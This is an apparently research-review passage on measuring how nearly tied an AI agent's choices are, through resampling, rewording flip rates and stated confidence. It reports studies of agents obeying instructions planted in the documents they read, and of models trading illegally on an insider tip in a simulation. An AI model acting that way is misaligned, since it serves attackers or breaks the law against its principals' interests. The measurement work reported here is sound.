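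A firm that only needs to decide which choices to refer to a manager needs far fewer runs. Suppose it runs each request three times in a simulated mailbox and refers the choice unless all three runs agree. It would refer 74% of choices with a 55–45 split and let through 97% of those with a 99–1 split. With five runs, it would refer 93% of the former and let through 95% of the latter. Mehta tried the three-run rule on 200 factual questions, and all three runs agreed on 54% to 65% of them, depending on the model.

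All these figures assume independent runs. Twenty steps within one run are not twenty independent samples, because each step builds on the agent's earlier output and, as Lin and colleagues note, errors across steps are correlated. Runs also stop being independent if they share a database or a mailbox. If the agent sends the customer a letter in the first run and finds it in the sent folder in the second, it faces a different choice the second time.

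### Settings that change the disagreement

Several settings, including temperature, change how often runs disagree even when the gap between the options stays the same. The one-word version of the mail case showed this for temperature. When the choice is a single token, an observer who knows the temperature can reverse its effect by multiplying the log-odds by the temperature. For example, a share of 88% at temperature 0.1 has log-odds of about 2, which become about 0.2 at temperature 1. No such conversion exists for an agent that reasons before it acts.

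Mehta ran four agents five times on each of 20 questions at several temperatures and counted the distinct sequences of actions. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to zero reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's average from 1.7 sequences per question to exactly 1, meaning that it took the same actions in every run of a question. The average for Llama 3.1 (70B) fell only from 3.3 to 2.3, so much of its variation remained.

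Truncated sampling instead discards the least probable tokens. A common version, top-p, keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a set total. With top-p at 0.95, a model that gives TELL 96% and ASK 4% can only answer TELL. A 55–45 split is unchanged, because neither word alone reaches the total. For a single token, this setting therefore makes lopsided choices look completely settled but doesn't affect near-ties.

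Providers may also handle these settings in unexpected ways. When Mehta first tested Gemini 3 Pro at a temperature of 0.7, more than 99% of runs produced identical actions. The endpoint did not fully apply the temperature unless the request also set top-p below 1. With top-p at 0.95, the model averaged 3.2 distinct sequences over ten runs. Before measuring a difficult case, an observer should check that the agent's actions vary on a request where variation is expected.

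Caching can produce the same false unanimity if the cache stores finished answers, because ten calls may then return ten copies of one sample. Mehta notes that prompt caching, in which the provider reuses its processing of the request, should affect speed but not the distribution of answers. Yagubyan's agents rarely repeated a reply word for word, so ten identical long letters at a temperature of 1 are a good reason to suspect cached answers. Adding a serial number to each request might get around the cache, but the requests would then no longer be identical.

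Training can also narrow the range of answers. In Liu's tests of Qwen3-14B, all ten answers fell into one group for 1% of questions with the base version, which was trained only to continue text, and for 28.5% with the version trained to follow instructions. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.5 did not restore the variety. In the main set of 790 questions, all ten answers still fell into one group for 38% of questions.

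The effect depends on the training recipe. Liu followed one family of models through its training stages and found rates of 0% for the base model, 1.5% after training on example answers, and 4% after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Another family trained in a similar sequence ended at 0.5%. The questions were factual, so the results show only that training can suppress variety. They don't measure how much it does so in value conflicts.

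Some researchers want to reduce disagreement. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train models to answer related requests consistently. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) reports that agents varied less after training that rewarded similarity between runs. An agent trained this way may still only slightly favor telling over asking, or asking over telling. If its choices have also become less noisy, its runs will agree, but a modest cue could reverse them all.

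Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, point out that a reasoning model may consider and discard several answers within one run, so some of its uncertainty doesn't appear as disagreement between samples. They tested how well agreement separates right answers from wrong ones in three such models, using AUROC, the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one. On mathematics, agreement had an AUROC of 0.71 with two samples and 0.79 with eight, on average slightly lower than that of the models' own stated confidence. In one model, agreement separated right answers from wrong ones less well after long reasoning than after short reasoning, even with the same total number of tokens.

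### Resampling an agent at its decision point

Rerunning the mail agent from the moment the email arrives mixes variation in its choice between telling and asking with variation in what it reads first. Suppose that in half of all runs it finds the fault record, and then tells the customer 95% of the time. In the other half it reads only the product manual, and tells the customer 15% of the time. Over all runs it tells the customer 55% of the time, which looks like a near-tie even though the agent clearly favors one option in each situation. The variation comes mostly from which document it opens.

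Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, separate these two kinds of variation. They write $s$ for the state an agent has reached, meaning everything in its context at that point, $p(s)$ for the chance of a given outcome from there, and $\bar y$ for the overall rate of that outcome. Then

$$\bar y(1-\bar y) = \text{Var}_s[p(s)] + \mathbb{E}_s[p(s)(1-p(s))]$$

The first term on the right is variation between states, and the second is variation within them. In the example, variation between states makes up 0.16 of the total 0.2475, so about 65% of the apparent indecision comes from differences in what the agent has read. To learn how close the choice was in the run the manager is looking at, the observer needs $p(s)$ for that run's state.

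Much of the variation in complete runs arises early. In Yagubyan's tests, 60% of the first differences between runs appeared in the first two steps. Mehta found that Llama's runs diverged by the second step for about half of the questions, and that questions with longer runs produced more distinct sequences in all four models. Rerunning the agent from the beginning therefore mixes the choice of interest with many smaller ones, and some runs may never reach that choice.

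The alternative is to restore the agent to the point just before its decision and sample from there. Jia and colleagues repeated an agent's recorded tool calls to rebuild the environment, checked that the prompt was byte-for-byte identical to the original, and let the agent continue several times. This method needs no access to the model's internals, so it works through an ordinary interface.

They used it to study whether agents obeyed instructions planted in the material they read. For Qwen3-8B without reasoning, 91% of the variance lay between states, so the outcome was nearly fixed once the agent had read the material. With reasoning, that figure fell to 62%, and the share of states with mixed outcomes rose from 7% to 28%. Reasoning increased disagreement among samples from the same state here because more of the decision happened after the agent had read the material.

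The restart therefore has to come before the reasoning about the choice. In one set of tasks, Jia and colleagues also cut the reasoning partway and sampled new endings. The first 30% of the reasoning settled 36% of the initial variance, and the first 70% settled 62%. If an observer restarts too late, the samples may agree only because of reasoning the agent has just done. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026), which describes a training method for agents, uses a suitable restart point, after one action ends and before the next reasoning step or tool call begins.

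Macar and colleagues resampled from individual sentences within a model's reasoning to find out which ones affected its decision. They had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview a job candidate and picked eight prompts on which its answer varied between samples, with an average of 46% yes. Sentences describing the candidate as overqualified made a no much more likely. The method requires a model that will continue from a partial chain of reasoning, which many commercial providers don't allow.

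*Branching On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that restoring a state and drawing fresh continuations gives an unbiased estimate for that state. The proof assumes that the observer picks the restart point before seeing the new continuations. Someone who tries many points and reports only the most divided one will overstate the disagreement. For a similar reason, the original run should not count as a sample if its outcome prompted the investigation.

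#### Which actions count as the same

An agent rarely takes exactly the same action in two runs, so anyone measuring disagreement must decide which differences matter. Yagubyan scored similarity between runs from 0 to 1 and found an average of 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the inputs the agents gave those tools. Variation in the inputs did not predict whether a task succeeded, and it was mostly harmless, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another.

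In the mail case, however, one of those details, the recipient, matters to the decision. Telling the customer and asking the manager may use the same email tool and differ only in the recipient. Comparing tool names would then show perfect agreement, while comparing complete messages would show almost none. The observer should classify by recipient and by whether the message discloses the fault, and ignore the greeting.

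Jia and colleagues used a rule of this kind. They counted an agent as obeying the planted instruction if it took a consequential action involving the attacker's account number, address or other identifier, even if it got a minor detail wrong, such as a payment's subject line. A stricter rule required the agent to achieve the attacker's goal in full. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning, 57% of the variance was between states under the stricter rule, compared with 62% under the first, so the conclusion was much the same. If two reasonable rules give very different shares, the observer should report both.

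#### Simulated tools

An auditor cannot take a hundred samples with live tools, because the customer might receive dozens of copies of the same letter. Live tools also change between runs. Yagubyan used ten simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input, so any difference between runs came from the model. If the choice appears in the agent's next action, a simpler method is to record the attempted tool call and block it. But an agent may look up the customer's order first and write the letter three steps later, in which case the simulation has to return realistic results for the intermediate calls.

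Randomness after the decision can also make the result harder to interpret. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), a system for training agents to use tools, samples alternative decisions from a recorded state at a temperature of 1, then runs all later steps at 0. Removing the later randomness makes it easier to attribute a different ending to the decision. An auditor who wants the share under real conditions should keep the agent's usual settings throughout.

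### Policies that never disagree

Some systems don't choose their actions by random sampling. OpenVLA-OFT, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction, computes its movements directly. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, ran it twice from the same 500 starting positions, and the outcomes differed in 4% of cases because of low-precision arithmetic on busy hardware. Apart from such numerical differences, a deterministic policy gives the same answer every time, whether it strongly favours one option or barely does, so sampling disagreement can't measure how close the choice was.

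Even where sampling works, repetition has another limit, because the same wording influences every sample. Li and colleagues could sample an older model, OpenVLA, which chooses its movements as tokens. It completed 85.6% of tasks with the instruction it had trained on and 47.6% with a paraphrase. Drawing four samples under the paraphrase and using the most central one raised success only to 58%. This reduced the noise but left most of the paraphrase's effect in place. Similarly, if the mail agent tells the customer in 60% of a thousand runs, the observer knows that rate quite precisely for that email, but not whether the agent would ask the manager instead if the same complaint were phrased differently.

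## Flip rates when the request is reworded

Customers with the same faulty kettle will describe it in different ways. To measure the mail agent's flip rate, an observer rewords the email without changing the facts and counts how often the agent's choice differs from the reference choice, usually the one it made on the original. An irrelevant change of wording may still slightly shift the gap between the options, which is more likely to reverse the agent's choice when the options were nearly tied.

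### Ways to count a flip

Suppose the agent tells the customer when it reads the original email, tells again on eight of ten rewordings, and asks the manager on the other two. An observer can summarise this in three ways:

- The average flip rate is the fraction of rewordings that changed the choice, here 20%.
- The any-flip measure records only whether at least one rewording changed the choice, so this email counts as a flip.
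- The pairwise contradiction rate is the fraction of all pairs of versions with different choices. The eleven versions form 55 pairs, of which 18 differ, or 33%.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, a test of models that answer questions about chest X-rays, give a formal definition of the any-flip measure. If $a_0$ is the model's answer to the original question and $a_1, \dots, a_m$ are its answers to $m$ rewordings, their definition amounts to

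$$\text{any flip} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_j = a_0]$$

Each term in the product is 1 if that rewording gets the same answer as the original and 0 otherwise. The result is therefore 0 only if no rewording changes the answer.

The any-flip rate grows with the number of rewordings. If each one has an independent chance $f$ of changing the choice, the chance of at least one flip over $m$ rewordings is

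$$1-(1-f)^m$$

If each rewording independently has a 5% chance of flipping the choice, the chance of at least one flip is 14% for three rewordings, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. An any-flip rate therefore means little without the number of rewordings.

Flips also tend to cluster in the same requests. If a tenth of all requests are near-ties that flip half the time and the rest never flip, the average flip rate is still 5%, but only about 10% of requests flip at least once in ten rewordings. The moral dilemmas of van Nuenen and Sachdeva show this clustering. Four models each judged three slightly edited versions of every dilemma, which gave each dilemma 12 chances to flip, and the average flip rate was 7.5%. If flips were independent, about 39% of the dilemmas would have had none, but 59% had none.

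Flip rates on the same data can differ widely depending on how a flip is defined. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded factual and mathematical questions, including a set of school mathematics problems that they reworded about eight times each. GPT-4.1's result on the original wording differed from its majority result across all wordings for 3% of these problems, but it was right on at least one wording and wrong on another for 15%.

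Readers also have to check which measure a paper reports. Sadanandan and Behzadan define the any-flip measure, but their main results are average rates per rewording. In their test on a subset of 500 questions, the any-flip and pairwise measures were closely correlated (r = 0.94) and ranked the models in the same order. So the choice of measure may affect the size of the reported number more than the ranking of models.

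The reference choice matters most near a tie. If the mail agent had asked the manager on its one run of the original email, the same ten rewordings would give an average flip rate of 80% instead of 20%. The pairwise rate would rise only from 33% to 44%. Running the original several times and using the majority choice as the reference makes it less likely that a chance result becomes the reference.

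### The retest baseline

Some flips would occur even if the request stayed the same. The retest baseline is the flip rate from repeating the original request. An agent with a 90% choice share departs from its usual choice in 10% of repeats, and two of its runs differ 18% of the time, which is its pairwise disagreement. Someone who runs the original and each rewording once should therefore expect an 18% flip rate from this agent even if the wording has no effect.

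Some researchers instead report how often three identical runs fail to agree, which gives a higher figure again.

| Choice share | One run differs from the usual choice | Two single runs differ | Three runs not unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 49.5% | 74% |
| 75% | 25% | 37.5% | 56% |
| 90% | 10% | 18% | 27% |
| 99% | 1% | 2% | 3% |

The baseline must use the same comparison as the flip rate. If the observer compares each single run of the reworded request with the majority choice from three runs of the original, the baseline should compare further single runs of the original with that same majority.

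Comparing the average flip rate with a correct baseline can still hide an effect of wording, because some rewordings make the usual choice more likely. Suppose an agent tells the customer 90% of the time on the original, 98% on one rewording and 70% on another. The rewordings have flip rates of 2% and 30%, which average 16%, only 6 points above the 10% baseline. With enough runs, it is better to estimate the share of runs with the usual choice for each wording and report how much the shares vary.

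The original and reworded requests should also run at the same time. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, asked GPT-4o the same question about a moral dilemma on 5 March and again on 14 March 2026. The share of "Yes" answers fell from 30% of 1,000 runs to 14% of 100, far more than chance would explain, although the model version was the same and the rates were stable within each session. He suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or other serving software. Testing the original wording on the first date and a rewording on the second would have wrongly attributed this 16-point drop to the wording.

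When the number of runs is limited, it is usually better to spread them over many wordings. Suppose an agent picks a given option in 50% of runs on average, and this share varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 20 points. A hundred runs of one wording estimate the average with a typical error of about 20 points, nearly all of it due to the choice of wording. Two runs each of fifty wordings reduce the error to about 5 points, and the repeated pairs also give a retest baseline, which is how often the choice flips when the wording stays the same.

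### Everyday dilemmas in eleven versions

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran the largest of these tests on moral choices. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each of their 2,939 dilemmas in eleven ways, then collected 129,156 judgments of the rewritten dilemmas from four other models at a temperature of 0.4. A model could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. They counted a flip when a model's single verdict on a rewritten dilemma differed from the majority verdict of its three runs on the original.

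The three surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one. Two rewrites changed the point of view, and six added a persuasive cue, such as a line saying the narrator's friends agreed with him.

| Model | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasive cues | Three identical runs not unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
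| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits cause little more than noise, because their 7.5% flip rate lies within the baseline range of 4% to 13%. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the baseline counts dilemmas on which three identical runs did not all agree, whereas a flip compares one run with a majority of three. If a dilemma has two plausible verdicts, comparing one run with a majority produces between a third and two thirds as many disagreements as checking whether three runs all agree. The comparable baseline for all four models combined is therefore about 3% to 6%, not 8.3%. With this correction, surface edits did have a small effect on every model except DeepSeek, whose flip rate falls inside its corrected range.

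The rates also depend on how finely the tester divides the verdicts. Across all eleven rewrites, GPT-4.1 flipped about 12% of the time and Qwen2.5 about 13%. Most of GPT-4.1's flips were between neighbouring verdicts, for example from blaming the narrator to blaming everyone. Only 28% of its flips reversed whether the narrator was at fault, compared with 78% of Qwen2.5's. If only those reversals count, the flip rates are about 3% for GPT-4.1 and 10% for Qwen2.5.

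Flips caused by persuasive cues should be interpreted differently from flips caused by surface edits, because persuasive cues can add evidence. If a narrator admits that he has reacted this way before, that is relevant information, and a changed verdict may be reasonable. A flip rate also doesn't show which way verdicts move. Measuring that requires matched cues for each option.

#### Changing the procedure

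Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also kept the dilemmas unchanged and varied how they asked for a verdict. Across 100 dilemmas, asking for the explanation before the verdict flipped 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the instructions into the system prompt, a separate message that developers use for standing instructions, flipped 22.5%. When the models received only the dilemma, with no request to judge it, 55% of verdicts changed.

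These figures are probably too high for the full set of dilemmas. GPT-4.1 had given each of the four main verdicts to an equal number of the 100 texts. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed only the other party, and those verdicts are the most stable.

The 55% figure has a further weakness, because another model had to sort the free-form replies into verdicts. In a check, that model agreed with two human raters on only 48% and 56% of replies, while the raters agreed with each other on 68%, so some of the apparent flips must be sorting errors. Others reflect a missing verdict rather than an opposing one, since 21% of the free-form replies gave advice without blaming or clearing anyone.

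Letting a model reason first made little difference to these results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three structured procedures in 67.8% of cases without extended reasoning and 69.2% with it. DeepSeek V3 did so in 58.6% of cases, and R1, the reasoning version, in 61.3%.

#### Does sampling disagreement predict flips?

To compare the two signals, van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran 200 of the original dilemmas 15 times on each model and computed the normalised entropy of each dilemma's verdicts. Dilemmas with higher entropy also flipped more often. The paper's abstract gives correlations between 0.37 and 0.71, depending on the model, but the main text gives 0.23 for GPT-4.1 and up to 0.49 for DeepSeek.

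The lower figures are safer because they come from a split sample, with runs 2 to 15 used to calculate the entropy and run 1 used as the reference verdict for counting flips. Without the split, an unusual verdict can raise the entropy and also help set the reference, which makes the rewordings seem to flip away from it. Chance alone can then produce a correlation. However, a single run is a noisy reference, which probably weakens the correlation somewhat.

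Even the split-sample result does not show that wording matters more near a tie, because verdicts near a tie also differ more often when the request is unchanged. An entropy of 0.4 corresponds to a 9–5 split between two verdicts, so two runs of an identical request would differ about 46% of the time. The curves fitted to the four models predict flips 35% to 55% of the time at that level. At an entropy of 0.05, they predict flips 15% to 25% of the time, whereas repetition alone would produce about 3%. On this evidence, rewording adds the most information about choices that looked settled when the same request was repeated.

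### When a rewording changes the question

A flip is evidence of a small margin only if both versions of the request present the same choice. To check this, Faghih and colleagues discarded rewordings that shared too many words with the original, had a language model judge whether the rest were requests for the same information, and used a second program to test whether each version implied the other. Human annotators then reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic checks in 92% to 98% of cases.

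Remaining errors in the rewordings matter most for stable models. When Faghih and colleagues required a second, stronger judge to approve each rewording of the school mathematics problems, the share of problems on which GPT-4.1 Mini's original result differed from its majority result fell from 2.7% to 1.4%. For Llama 3 (8B), it fell only from 13.7% to 13.1%. Up to half of GPT-4.1 Mini's flips may therefore have come from faulty rewordings.

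Sadanandan and Behzadan used an even stricter test, keeping a rewording only if it would have the same yes-or-no answer as the original for every possible chest X-ray. A value conflict has no answer key to check a rewording against. For the mail agent, an observer can at least check that both emails state the same facts and make the same request. It is harder to judge whether a difference in tone should matter, because a customer's anxiety may be a legitimate reason for the agent to reply sooner.

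#### Changing the point of view

Point-of-view rewrites had the largest effect of the three families in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's test. Retelling the story in the third person flipped 27.3% of verdicts, and retelling it in the first person without the forum's slang flipped 21.3%. Two reviewers read 100 rewritten dilemmas of all kinds and agreed that every one preserved the core conflict.

The two reviewers agreed less about unintended changes. One found them in 19 of the texts and the other in 8, and their overall agreement implies that they flagged only one text in common. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a new point of view can alter how responsible or distant a person seems, which may be morally relevant. A narrator who asks whether he was wrong also shows some doubt, which a neutral third-person account can lose.

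The models also received different instructions with these rewrites. The prompt for the original posts named the forum and used the forum's own verdict labels, while the prompt for the rewritten posts requested an analysis of an ethical dilemma and used new labels. Since a change of procedure alone flipped more than a fifth of verdicts in the smaller sample, we can't tell how much of the 24.3% is due to the point of view. A cleaner test would use the same neutral instructions for both versions.

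#### Adding a "not"

Negation causes even more trouble. Sadanandan and Behzadan's automatic judge rejected 93% of the rewordings that used it, because they did not ask the same question as the original. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) built its whole test on negation. It presented 14 dilemmas to 23 models, with four versions of a proposal for each dilemma, and asked whether the model agreed. In one dilemma, a repairman cannot afford surgery for his daughter and could rob a store. The four proposals were that the family should rob the store, should not rob it, should save the daughter even if that means robbery, and should not save her if that means robbery.

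Elkins and Chun count disagreement with a negative proposal as endorsement of the robbery. Their index is the highest endorsement rate across the four forms minus the lowest, so it runs from 0 to 1. The index averaged 0.52 over 39,975 decisions and ranged from 0 for Gemini 3 Flash to 1 for OLMo 3 (7B), a small open model.

Sampling noise makes up part of any such index. Each rate came from about 30 runs, and a model that endorsed the action half the time whatever the wording would still score about 0.19 on average. Elkins and Chun count anything below 0.2 as robust, so noise alone could bring a model nearly to that threshold.

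The more serious problem is that disagreeing with "they should not" does not mean agreeing with "they should". Someone who thinks the robbery is permissible but not required can consistently reject both statements. That person would be counted as endorsing the robbery 0% of the time in the first form and 100% in the second, and would get the worst possible score. The fourth form is more doubtful still, because a model may reject it on the grounds that the daughter could be saved another way. The small open models rejected it 97% of the time.

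Models answer differently when asked whether they should do something than when asked whether it is morally permissible. When Himmelreich asked GPT-4o Mini whether it should push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, it answered yes in at most 7% of runs. When he asked whether pushing the man was morally permissible, it answered yes in 92%. He warns against drawing strong conclusions from this model's answers, though, because in a related dilemma it kept answering "Yes" even after he swapped the meanings of "Yes" and "No".

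In Elkins and Chun's test, small open models disagreed with 71% of the "should" proposals and 80% of the "should not" ones. This fits a belief that the actions are permissible, but it also fits a habit of disagreeing with whatever the prompt proposes. Proposing that each action is permissible would help to tell the two apart, because a model that believes this would agree, while one with the habit would disagree. Elkins and Chun acknowledge that their "should" and "should not" forms may differ in what they suggest, because "should not rob" implies that someone was considering robbery.

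Negation is safer to use with the mail agent's choice if the agent must either tell the customer now or wait for the manager. "Should you tell the customer now?" and "Should you wait for the manager?" then have opposite answers. Asking "Which will you do?" avoids the problem with negation altogether.

### A refusal mistaken for a moral stance

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, meaning it more often favoured saving the greater number. They took this as evidence that reasoning makes models more utilitarian.

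Himmelreich repeated the test with GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models, then varied the prompt. He ran each version 100 times. The original prompt mentioned the trolley problem by name and asked "Should I pull the lever?" GPT-4o said yes in 14% of runs, said no in 17%, and refused or gave no clear answer in the other 69%. When he described the situation instead of naming it, GPT-4o said yes every time. When he asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, it said yes in 99% of runs.

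Dropping the unclear answers to the original prompt would give a choice share of 45% and make the dilemma look like a near-tie. Under the fuller description, the same choice was unanimous. The fuller description mainly changed whether the model answered at all, so the low rate of "Yes" did not show that GPT-4o objected to pulling the lever.

Himmelreich attributes the refusals to the request for advice in "Should I". This request cannot be the whole cause, because the version that described the scenario replaced only the opening phrase and produced no refusals. Perhaps the combination of a named dilemma and a request for advice triggered them.

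Refusals also obscured the results for the footbridge case, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man to his death. The reasoning model o3-mini refused in 86% of runs on the original prompt and said yes in 2%. When the prompt described the scenario, it never refused and said yes in 71%. GPT-4o's trolley answers had varied widely, but in the footbridge case it said no at least 97% of the time on all four versions. Answers to a lopsided choice should be this stable when the question is reworded.

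A flip count should therefore keep refusals separate, as a choice share should. If the mail agent declines to act on one wording, that does not show it now prefers to ask the manager.

### An agent with an inside tip

Agents that take actions can be as sensitive to wording as models that only give verdicts. In one simulation, an agent manages shares for a firm close to bankruptcy and receives a tip about an unannounced merger. Trading on the tip is illegal but might save the firm. Researchers tested seven models on 36 versions of this scenario, with 300 runs of each at a temperature of 0.7.

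Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B refused to trade on the tip whatever the wording. The other four models were far less consistent, and three of them never traded under one wording but did so in 70% to 88% of runs under another. With 300 runs per wording, chance alone would typically separate the highest and lowest of 36 rates by only about 12 percentage points.

The test of company names is the cleanest evidence because some other versions also changed small facts, such as the loss on the shares. Llama 3.3 (70B) traded on the tip in 88% of runs when its employer was Phoenix Asset Management, 77% for WhiteStone Inc, 53% for Granite Capital and 43% for Meridian Partners. The logistic margin in favour of trading was 2.0 for Phoenix and −0.3 for Meridian.

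A shift of 2.3 is slightly more than the margin of a choice with a 90% share. Anyone who tested only the Phoenix version would have concluded that Llama strongly favoured trading, which was correct for that wording.

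## What a model says about its own confidence

Asking an agent how confident it is takes far less compute than sampling its answer repeatedly or testing reworded prompts. However, most confidence prompts are about whether an answer is correct, not how close the choice was.

### Three questions about one choice

After the mail agent has told the customer about the faulty switch, an observer could ask it any of these questions:

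- Is it right to tell the customer?
- If you received this email 100 times, how often would you tell the customer?
- How close were the two options?

Suppose the agent thinks either action is acceptable and gives them nearly equal weight. It can truthfully say that it is 95% sure its choice is acceptable, that it would make the same choice in 55 of 100 runs, and that the decision was very close. A firm that let through every message with a stated confidence above 90% would let this near-tie through, even though the agent had reported everything accurately. Conversely, an agent that tells the customer in 99 of 100 runs may be only 60% sure that this is right, because it can't check the fault report.

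Asking the model whether the action is right therefore gives no information about the margin. Its answer about 100 emails is a choice share, which converts directly into a margin. Asking how close the options were gives some information about the margin, but only about the gap between the options, not the noise, and "very close" has no fixed unit.

A slight change in the wording of a confidence question can change what it measures. When two options are nearly tied, an agent may be 95% sure that telling is acceptable but only about 50% sure that it is the best option. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people who had decided how much money to send to someone else rated how certain they were that the amount was "actually your best decision, given your preferences". That wording suits a conflict between values because it refers to the respondent's own preferences and doesn't require a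 known correct answer.

Research on language models mostly uses verbalized confidence to predict correctness. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), for instance, gives the model ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each standing for a range of probabilities that its answer is correct.

### Ways to ask, and their faults

The simplest format is a number from 0 to 100 given alongside the answer. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) uses a percentage split, where 100% means a complete preference for option A and 0% a complete preference for option B. An answer of 50% means a tie, so this format comes closer to a question about the margin between the options. *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (2025) avoids scales by showing a model two questions it has answered and asking which answer it is more confident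 about. A manager with a queue of messages could adapt this by asking which of two choices was closer to a tie.

If different ways of measuring a model's confidence captured the same thing, they would rank its answers in roughly the same order. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) tested this in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, using factual and mathematical questions on five small Qwen2.5 models. They asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 100 and as one of five labels. They also had the models choose whether to answer or pass in a game where a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass scored 0. They set in advance a minimum rank correlation of 0.60 for two formats to count as agreeing. The correlation was 0.13 between the number and the label, 0.25 between the label and the game, and −0.07 between the number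 and the game.

The numbers also bunched near the top of the scale. The models stated 90 or more for 13,121 of 15,000 answers, but passed on 27% of those same questions in the game. A model with probability $p$ of being right earns on average

$$p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$$

points by answering, so it should answer whenever $p$ is above two thirds. A model that acted on a stated confidence of 90 would never pass.

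Larger models and reasoning models also tend to state high confidence. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that Gemma 4 (31B) stated a confidence of 100 for more than 98% of its answers on one set of questions. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per problem from three reasoning models. Each model stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of its responses, and its confidence in wrong answers also clustered at high values. If an agent states 95 for almost every choice, its stated confidence can't distinguish a 55% choice share from a 99% one.

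Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, suggest that part of this overconfidence comes from the prompt itself. When a model knows little about a subject, seeing a claim in the prompt makes it more willing to accept the claim. It might put 60% on a person having been born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% on 1990. Their remedy is to ask about each alternative on its own and divide by the total. Leaving out the weights they use for overlapping claims, the corrected confidence in a claim $c_0$ is

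$$\frac{f(c_0)}{\max\left(1, \sum_c f(c)\right)}$$

where $f(c)$ is the stated confidence in claim $c$, and the sum covers $c_0$ and its alternatives. If the mail agent says in separate sessions that it is 90% sure telling is the best option and 80% sure asking is, the corrected figure for telling is 53%. The correction makes sense only when the claims exclude each other. Had the observer asked whether each option was acceptable, 90% and 80% could both be accurate, and there would be nothing to correct.

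### Calibration and ranking

Calibration is one of two kinds of score for a set of stated confidences. It measures how closely the stated confidence matches how often the answers are right, and is usually summarized as the expected calibration error. To compute this error, an observer sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the absolute difference between average confidence and the fraction correct in each bin, and averages the differences, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it.

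AUROC measures only how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Suppose a model gives confidences of 90, 90 and 70 for three right answers, and 90 and 60 for two wrong ones. Of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer has the higher confidence in three and the lower in one, and the other two are ties. Counting each tie as half gives 4 out of 6, or an AUROC of 0.67.

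A model can do well on one score and badly on the other. If it is right on 28% of questions and always says 28%, its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie. Ghosh and colleagues found a milder version of this. They compared signals on 842 questions, of which the models had answered 28% correctly. After conversion to calibrated probabilities, stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.037, and agreement across ten samples had 0.070. Yet agreement separated right answers from wrong ones much better. To show this, they broke down the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

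$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability measures calibration error using squared differences. Resolution measures how far accuracy at each confidence level departs from overall accuracy, and uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy. Agreement had twice the resolution of stated confidence (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171, where lower is better). Stated confidence had looked well calibrated largely because it stayed near the overall accuracy.

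Both kinds of score also work for choices that have no right answer, if the observer checks stated confidence against fresh runs. If the agent says it will tell the customer with probability $c$ and its true choice share is $p$, the expected squared error is

$$p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$$

The expected squared error is smallest when the stated confidence $c$ equals the true share $p$. If the true share is 55%, a stated confidence of 55% gives an expected error of 0.25, and a stated confidence of 90% gives 0.37. To compute AUROC, the observer could use choice shares to label some requests as near-ties and others as settled, then find how often a random near-tie gets a lower stated confidence than a random settled choice.

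### How stated confidence compares with other signals

Del and colleagues asked their three open reasoning models to state their confidence with every answer on 17 tasks in mathematics, science and the humanities. They scored stated confidence, agreement between samples, and the plain average of the two. When they drew several samples, they averaged stated confidence only over the samples that gave the most common answer. The AUROC figures in the table are averages over the three models.

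| Field | Stated confidence, 1 sample | Stated confidence, 8 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Both combined, 2 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Other sciences | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 |
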